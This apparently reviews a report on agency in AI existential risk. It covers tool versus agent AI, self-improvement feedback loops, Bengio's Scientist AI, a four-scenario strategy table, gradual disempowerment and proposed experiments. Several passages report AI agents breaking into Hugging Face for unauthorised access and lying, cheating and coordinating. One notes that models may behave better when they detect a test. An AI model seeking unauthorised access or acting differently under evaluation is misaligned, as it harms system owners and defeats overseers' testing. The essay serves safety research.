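| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views contradict each other. If the group settles the first two questions by vote and then applies the rule, it will release a drug that two of its three members would have held back. To predict what the group will do, you have to know how it makes decisions, not just what most members want.

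Katzke concludes that whether a set of AI systems forms an agent depends on how it is organised and on the pressures that shaped it. This seems right, and the organisation can arise without anyone designing it. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face formed a team that OpenAI never intended.

### Why tools might lose to agents

Gwern gives two reasons to think that people will prefer agents, and the more familiar one is economic. Most people would rather be driven somewhere than get directions from Google Maps. Keeping a human in the loop also limits how fast a system can act. If a person overseeing a trading program accounts for half of the time each decision takes, even an instantaneous program would only double the speed of the process.

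The time people spend checking an AI's work matters more as AI improves. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to do a piece of work and a person takes one hour to check it. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the whole job takes about 65 minutes, and the check takes 60 of them. A competitor who skips the check finishes in under six minutes.

The person may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. But chess is an easy case for removing the human, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. In other work, we may need a person to notice when a plan achieves its stated goal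 in an unacceptable way. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the spread of agents, though the pressure to use them will remain.

Gwern also argues that agents will be better at *thinking*. A system learns more efficiently if it can choose which examples to study, how long to spend on each question, when to look something up, and which experiment to run next. For example, medical researchers who analyse results as they come in can often stop a trial after a fraction of the patients a fixed design would need. Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

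This argument uses "action" very broadly. Gwern counts a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine as an action, and the trial's researchers can write their stopping rule in advance. Neither requires a system with lasting aims in the outside world. The argument shows that making choices improves intelligence, but a system that Karnofsky would still call a tool could make many of those choices.

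A reply to Gwern's essay grants that people will build agents, but argues that most of the intelligence comes from training a model to make predictions on a fixed set of data, which is a very effective way to use computing power. On this view, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, was mostly an "intelligence forklift": a predictor that took 99.9% of the computation, plus a light adapter that made it a useful chatbot. Developers have since put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, so the figure is out of date. The reply is still good evidence that a system can become very capable without much training in how to act. But if the predictor takes nearly all of the computation, turning it into an agent takes little extra computation, which gives less reason to hope that such a system will stay a tool.

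### The point of critical rationality

Katzke suggests that pressure may also come from the AI itself. Being more rational helps with almost any goal, so an agent rational enough to realise this may try to become more rational. Katzke calls the level at which this starts the "point of critical rationality", or R. Above R, an agent that can improve its own rationality keeps doing so, and it approaches ideal rationality in a feedback loop. If agents only start to seek power at a higher level, P, then R is the point of no return. Developers who plan to stop just short of P will be too late, because an agent above R will reach P by itself.

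Katzke adds that the agent must be able to reflect on its own rationality, which requires beliefs about things like evidence and logic as well as about its surroundings. It also needs an effective way to improve, and the technical skill and freedom to use it. Humans can reflect on their own reasoning and sometimes try to improve it, but nobody has rapidly approached perfect rationality, presumably because we have no very effective way to do it. A lot therefore depends on whether AI agents will have one.

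The agent must also choose to improve itself, which it might not do even if improvement would be useful. *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of Gallow's paper, concludes that we shouldn't assume an agent with random desires is more likely than not to choose to enhance its own cognition, a step that leaves a lot to chance. This is weaker evidence about the agents Katzke has in mind, which have human-like goals. But an agent with inconsistent desires has another reason to hesitate, because making them consistent could mean giving some up. Someone who loves dessert might turn down a pill that removed the craving, even if it would make their life easier.

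Katzke doesn't discuss what happens if P is *below* R. In that case, agents start seeking power before they seek to improve themselves, and developers would have to stop at P. The first agents to seek power would at least be fairly poor reasoners, so people would have a better chance of catching them. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for this order, at least for small amounts of power. It also suggests that P isn't a fixed level, because an agent may seek power only when it has no honest way to do its task.

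The feedback loop may not need a self-improving agent. Rob Wiblin, introducing a 2026 interview with the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, says that the leading companies are trying to get current models to design their successors as soon as possible. If the companies succeed, AI could become more rational because its developers want it to, whether or not the AI has that goal.

### Agents in late 2026

Gwern was right about what companies would build. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues, 2025) described the leading companies as increasingly focused on agents that could do almost any task a human can. As of late 2026, those companies' models routinely work as agents, alone or in teams. The commercial pressure to build agents remains despite their misbehaviour in recent months. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*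 (2026) that some of what agents did would be criminal if a human had done it.

This doesn't settle whether a non-agentic system could match them, because nobody has tried to build one at close to the same scale. The most developed attempt is Bengio's "Scientist AI". In June 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

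### Scientist AI

LawZero divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (what a system can do in the world), each of which comes in degrees. It plans to maximise intelligence while limiting the other two. In the 2025 proposal, one component generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and his co-authors want to use the system to help human scientists, to check AI agents' actions before they happen, and to help build smarter AI safely. They say it can design experiments by calculating probabilities, without an agent trained by reinforcement learning. If that works, it would answer much of Gwern's argument about learning.

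*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the latest version. Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. The Scientist AI's training data instead separates facts from claims. A web page saying that a drug is safe enters the data as "this author wrote that the drug is safe", and the predictor has to estimate whether the drug *is* safe as part of explaining why the author wrote it. Similarly, it treats someone's plea not to be switched off as something to explain rather than imitate.

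The predictor's other main feature is "consequence invariance," which means that its training never rewards it for what its answers bring about. It can still forecast what will happen if it gives a certain answer. Developers also can't choose between versions of the predictor by how well things went after people used them. Later observations can go into the data for a future version, but only as more facts to explain.

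Separate code then decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate how likely some specified harm is with and without the answer. Suppose the developers allow anything less than a threefold increase in the odds. If the odds of harm are one in a million without the answer and four in a million with it, the system withholds the answer. This check isn't enough alone, because small increases can compound. Ten answers that each double the odds would all pass, but together they could raise the odds about a thousandfold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers must check or assume that the total stays within a safe limit.

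Their main result is a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would push the total risk over that limit despite the check. They sort all possible predictors into bands according to how well they do on the training objective. Let *R* (unrelated to Katzke's R) be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and let *C* be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every point in training:

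chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can multiply that proportion by no more than a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof is short because the limit holds in each band and therefore overall. The main question is whether *C* and *R* are really small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot severely harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies for each of them. If each of those 10,000 mistakes had an independent 1% chance, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present the number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number depends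 heavily on independence, and a neural network's mistakes tend to have common causes. A predictor that consistently underestimates one kind of psychological harm could make all 10,000 mistakes because of that single flaw.

They argue that *C* is small because training doesn't reward causing harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but nobody can directly calculate either number in practice. Researchers could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that *R* is small.

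The theorem also covers only dangers that come from the predictor itself, not misuse or agents that people build on top of it. An honest predictor will still miss a hazard that its data don't reveal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but the case for accuracy depends on assumptions that Bengio and colleagues haven't yet tested. One is that the predictor will learn to tell truth from mere assertion in subjects where nearly all its data are assertions.

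Critics have revived the old objections to tool AI. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* points out that if you ask such a system how to cure cancer, its answer might include building an agent to do it. The check on harmful answers is meant to catch cases like this, but it can only do so if the predictor recognises the danger. The same critique argues that a passive system may not do science as well as one that actively seeks information.

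One reader argues in a comment on the 2025 proposal that the line between agents and non-agents is too sharp, because an AI that merely rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays its top-rated move. Another commenter suggests what seems a better approach. Training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it rewards outcomes in the world, the longer it waits to measure them, and the tighter the feedback between the system and its surroundings. An AI trained for years to raise a company's share price would be at one extreme, and a system trained only on the accuracy of its answers is at the other. Today's language models are well short of the first extreme. Scientist AI doesn't have to be free of agency in every sense to be much safer than the AI trained to raise a share price.

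Even LawZero's researchers are now working on agentic versions of their predictor. Wiblin reports that Bengio believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin also notes critics' worry that the leading models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI.

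## Four scenarios and the research each one calls for

Katzke leaves open whether TAI will be agentic by default and whether agentic TAI would seek power by default. The report ends by combining the possible answers into four scenarios, each with its own strategy. Katzke calls this part speculative and offers it as a starting point for further work.

| | Agents would seek power by default | Agents would not seek power by default |
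|---|---|---|
| **TAI is agentic by default** | **1.** Don't build TAI | **3.** Turn to other threats, and to the moral status of AI agents |
| **TAI is not agentic by default** | **2.** Don't build agents, and develop defences against them | **4.** Treat AI as a tool, and focus on misuse and other non-agentic risks |

In scenario 1, some important tasks need an agent, and the agents that can do them are rational and complex enough to seek power. Catastrophe is then the default outcome, so Katzke advises against building TAI at all. The online essay *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* reaches a similar view of the danger, citing the economic and military incentives to build agents and the difficulty of checking the goals of systems that developers train rather than specify. Katzke's strategy goes much further than the slowdown that the leaders of several AI companies backed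 in 2026, which would only delay TAI.

In scenario 2, TAI arrives as a collection of services like Drexler's, and nobody has a special incentive to build agents. But any agent that someone did build would probably seek power, and one could be enough to cause a catastrophe. This is an example of the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each take a dangerous step alone, so it happens if even one of them decides badly. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of building such an agent, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 64%. Katzke therefore recommends using the superintelligent services to develop defences as quickly as possible.

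In scenario 3, AI agents are common but don't seek power by default, so other threats matter more. Katzke adds that agency may be related to moral patienthood, or having interests that matter morally. If so, people might have to treat AI agents as peers. Moral patienthood would presumably require more than the minimal agency of a chess program.

In scenario 4, AI is neither agentic nor power-seeking, and misuse and other non-agentic threats dominate. Focusing on misuse would take more than one strategy. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* finds that many misuse risks call for approaches that seem to contradict each other. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few people would make it harder for terrorists to get, but easier for those few people to abuse.

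### Small grids and large ones

Scenario planners often build a two-by-two grid like this one. Katzke's February 2024 post on scenario planning also gives a three-by-three example, which combines three guesses about when human-level AI will arrive with three levels of difficulty in making it safe. Such a grid can show how parameters interact. If we consider each parameter separately, we might prefer AI to arrive later and to be easy to make safe. But if it is easy to make safe, we might prefer it sooner.

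The number of scenarios grows quickly as planners add parameters. Hua and Belfield (2023), in *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under AI Development Scenarios*, used four parameters with three possible values each and one with six, which gives 486 combinations. They mostly examined the parameters one at a time, which kept the work manageable but left out most of the interactions between parameters that make a grid useful.

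Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) used 14 parameters in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. Four parameters had four possible values and ten had three, giving 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. The researchers collected 79 survey responses on how likely each value was and 42 on how much impact it would have. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort pairs of values with similar scores into four groups, which they wrote up as scenarios. These range from "Balancing Act", in which advanced AI takes more than 40 years, to "Emergence", in which AI improves very suddenly during an arms race.

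The respondents rated each value separately, and Kilian and colleagues scored a pair by averaging the ratings of its two members. Human-level general AI was rated 0.74 for impact and a competitive race to develop it was rated 0.5, so the pair scored about 0.6. Katzke says this method accounts for how the parameters depend on each other, but an average can't show that two things are worse together than apart. The researchers also chose the number of clusters, so the data didn't show that there are four main futures.

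Some planners don't use a grid. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five stories, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, chosen partly because they were varied and thought-provoking.

With only four scenarios, Katzke can explain why each strategy fits its scenario, and readers can check the reasoning, which would be nearly impossible with millions of combinations. But the analysis leaves out everything except the two chosen parameters. Katzke estimates that people can reason through about four to six parameters, so the report could have included a few more.

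### Problems with the table

The most important omission is how hard it is to make agents safe. "By default" means "if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it", and in scenario 1 the obvious effort is to build agents that don't seek power. Carlsmith argued that this would be much harder than building agents that do, but he didn't argue that it was impossible. "Don't build TAI" is good advice if developers can't learn to build safe agents in time, which depends on how hard the problem is and how long they have.

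A ban would also have to last. In the February post, Katzke points out that a 1% annual risk compounds to about 63% over a century. The same is true of a ban that someone has a 1% chance of breaking each year.

The table also turns matters of degree into yes-or-no questions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sought unauthorised access but not lasting power. They could fit scenario 1, where Katzke's advice is not to build TAI, or scenario 3, where the advice is to get along with it. The title of another online post, *Agency is not a natural kind*, suggests doubt about whether agency is a real category. One reader replied that agency is a useful scientific concept, like many in biology. That seems right, but we would still have to decide where to draw the line between the rows.

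In the bottom row, "power-seeking by default" has to describe how an agent *would* behave if someone built one. Scenarios 2 and 4 could therefore look exactly the same until the first capable agent appeared. Without good evidence about how such an agent would behave, people would have to prepare for scenario 2 even if they were in scenario 4.

People's choices also partly determine which row we end up in. Katzke notes in the February post that some actors can change a parameter that others have to treat as fixed. A small charity can't do much about whether AI is agentic, but a leading AI company can. Companies' current products suggest we're heading for the top row, while LawZero is trying to make the bottom row possible. Governments could try to influence the outcome too, as *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* recommends.

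Katzke holds capability fixed and leaves out timing, so scenario 1 covers both agents that start seeking power while still weak enough to catch and agents that start only once they are superhuman.

The strategies mostly describe what to avoid. Katzke's February post had suggested that planners might do better with "theories of victory", which describe how humanity could get through the transition safely. Beard similarly argues in an online discussion of agency that we also need to know how to make AI go well, and that imagining a hostile agent may not help much with that. Thinking of AI as an agent can still be a good precaution, just as the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them.

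Katzke's report seems to have had little public response. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* also appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for discussing AI safety research. On another forum, one reader thanked Katzke for the clear thinking, and nobody objected. Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* describes the report in one sentence and lists no influence on policy or teaching, though it lists such influence for several other publications. In December 2024 the organisation compared three global strategies for governing AI. It defined its scenarios by timelines and the difficulty of alignment, which are the two most obvious omissions from Katzke's table.

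### Catastrophe without an AI agent

The strategies for scenarios 3 and 4 depend on what else could go wrong. According to one reply to Carlsmith, AI could cause an existential catastrophe without planning or understanding power, because people can do both. Someone who wants to rule the world could use an AI that is superb at hacking, persuasion and analysis but has no plans of its own. They could decide what it should do next, hide what it was doing, and run more copies as their power grew. In a similar case on a much smaller scale, people did all the planning for the Stuxnet computer worm, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

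This can still be seen as a case of dangerous agency, because the person and the AI together have all the properties Carlsmith was worried about. But it arguably matters where the agency is located. We can use laws and access controls against a person, and a person who directs AI systems leaves traces, such as messages and movements of money, and can direct only so many systems at once.

This is a good answer for anyone choosing a strategy, but its last point also makes the catastrophe less likely, because taking over the world this way will be hard if human attention is the bottleneck. The reply also depends on advanced capability arriving well before reliable planning, which looks less plausible now that companies routinely use AI as agents. Whether a tyrant's success would count as an existential catastrophe depends on how we read Katzke's definition. One human would still have control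 but humanity as a whole would not, and the loss would have to be permanent.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humanity could lose control even if nobody tried to take it. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does most of the work, generates most of the tax revenue and runs the security forces, leaders will have much less reason to care what people want. States funded mainly by oil already show a mild version of this, because they depend less on their citizens.

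Competition would help drive this process, for the same reason it favours agents over tools. Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. All of this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough.

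People might remain rich while losing their influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food. Even the first outcome would be an existential catastrophe by Katzke's definition if the loss of control were permanent.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People have often resisted or redirected new technologies, and Jedlička expects AI to cause serious social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and say that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, while governments could use AI to stop protests before they start. This explains well why resistance might fail late in the process, but it is less convincing about the early stages, when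 people still have jobs, votes and the ability to strike. Gradual disempowerment therefore seems like a serious possibility, but not the natural end point of current trends.

It may not be entirely free of agency either. Katzke accepts that states and companies can be agents, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest that an AI-run state might come to put its own survival above its citizens' interests. Such a state would be a power-seeking agent even if none of the AI systems inside it were. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes scenarios in which humanity dies out without any single human or AI causing it.

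These arguments show that Katzke's strategies for scenarios 3 and 4 need much more detail, though they don't refute the table, since Katzke says that other threats would become the main ones in those scenarios. Gradual disempowerment might be most likely in scenario 3, because people would find it easiest to hand everything over to obedient, capable agents. Treating the agents as collaborators wouldn't help unless people also kept some real power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) suggests that much of the work would be "downstream", in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

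In scenario 4, people would still take the final actions, which should slow the process down. But a tool has no moral judgment of its own, so it might be easier to misuse. Kilian and colleagues also modelled one of their scenarios on CAIS, and the main danger in it was misaligned goals and networks of AI systems running out of control, rather than misuse.

### Deciding what to work on

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much the probabilities matter. Suppose a funder can support only one strategy, and each strategy helps only in its own scenario. Stopping TAI reduces the chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points in scenario 1, where the danger is great but a ban is hard to achieve. Defences reduce it by 20 points in scenario 2, and the strategies for scenarios 3 and 4 reduce it by 5 points each. The table shows the probability of each scenario, followed by the average number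 of points its strategy would remove:

| Scenario and strategy | Agency 80%, power-seeking 50% | Agency 80%, power-seeking 20% | Agency 50%, power-seeking 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop TAI | 40%: **3.2** | 16%: 1.3 | 25%: 2.0 |
| 2. Build defences | 10%: 2.0 | 4%: 0.8 | 25%: **5.0** |
| 3. Other threats, moral status | 40%: 2.0 | 64%: **3.2** | 25%: 1.3 |
| 4. Misuse and other risks | 10%: 0.5 | 16%: 0.8 | 25%: 1.3 |

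The funder should start by trying to stop TAI. The work for scenario 3 looks better if power-seeking becomes less likely, and defences look better if agency becomes less likely. The probability of agency doesn't affect the choice between scenarios 1 and 3, because both assume that TAI is agentic. Stopping TAI is the better of those two options whenever the chance of power-seeking is above about 38%.

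The example also shows why research could be valuable. A funder who knew which scenario was coming could always choose the matching strategy. With the probabilities in the first column, that would remove 7.7 points on average, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy chosen without that knowledge. If the answer came early enough to use, it would therefore add 4.5 points, which is more than any single strategy removes on average.

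Katzke says that the remaining questions are empirical: whether TAI will be a planning agent, how rational it will be, and what goals it will have. To study the first question, researchers could measure how much performance developers lose by not using agents. They could give the same model the same long project twice, once as an agent and once as an adviser to people who carry out the work. If the adviser falls further behind with each new generation of models, agency by default looks more likely. Researchers could also use the seven capacities in Chai and Railton's profile to see which aspects of agency account for the agent's advantage. Planning might help a lot and autonomy very little, in which case developers could keep planning and limit autonomy.

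To study rationality, researchers could ask one copy of a model to list every way of finishing a task, including forbidden ones, and then watch what another copy does. If the list leaves out getting extra computer access, the second copy may be harmless only because it hasn't found that option. It would be more reassuring if the list included the option and the second copy still didn't take it. Researchers could also interrupt agents during long projects to see whether they return to their plans, since an agent that easily drops its plans is less likely to carry out a slow attempt to gain power.

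To study goals, researchers could train copies of a model on different kinds of work, such as running errands and growing a business, and then give each copy the same chance to gain unauthorised access. They could vary the odds of success and the value of the honest alternative to find the point at which each copy takes that chance, as in Carlsmith's example of the employee who could steal $10 million. They should include some impossible tasks, like those in the Hugging Face case.

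In all of these experiments, a capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The experiments also can't provide direct evidence about systems far more capable than the ones researchers can study. Trends across several generations of models would be better evidence than one good result.

Gradual disempowerment calls for different measurements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how much money AI spends without supervision, how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI, and how much of what people read and watch is AI-generated. Researchers can collect these figures without first agreeing on what counts as an agent.
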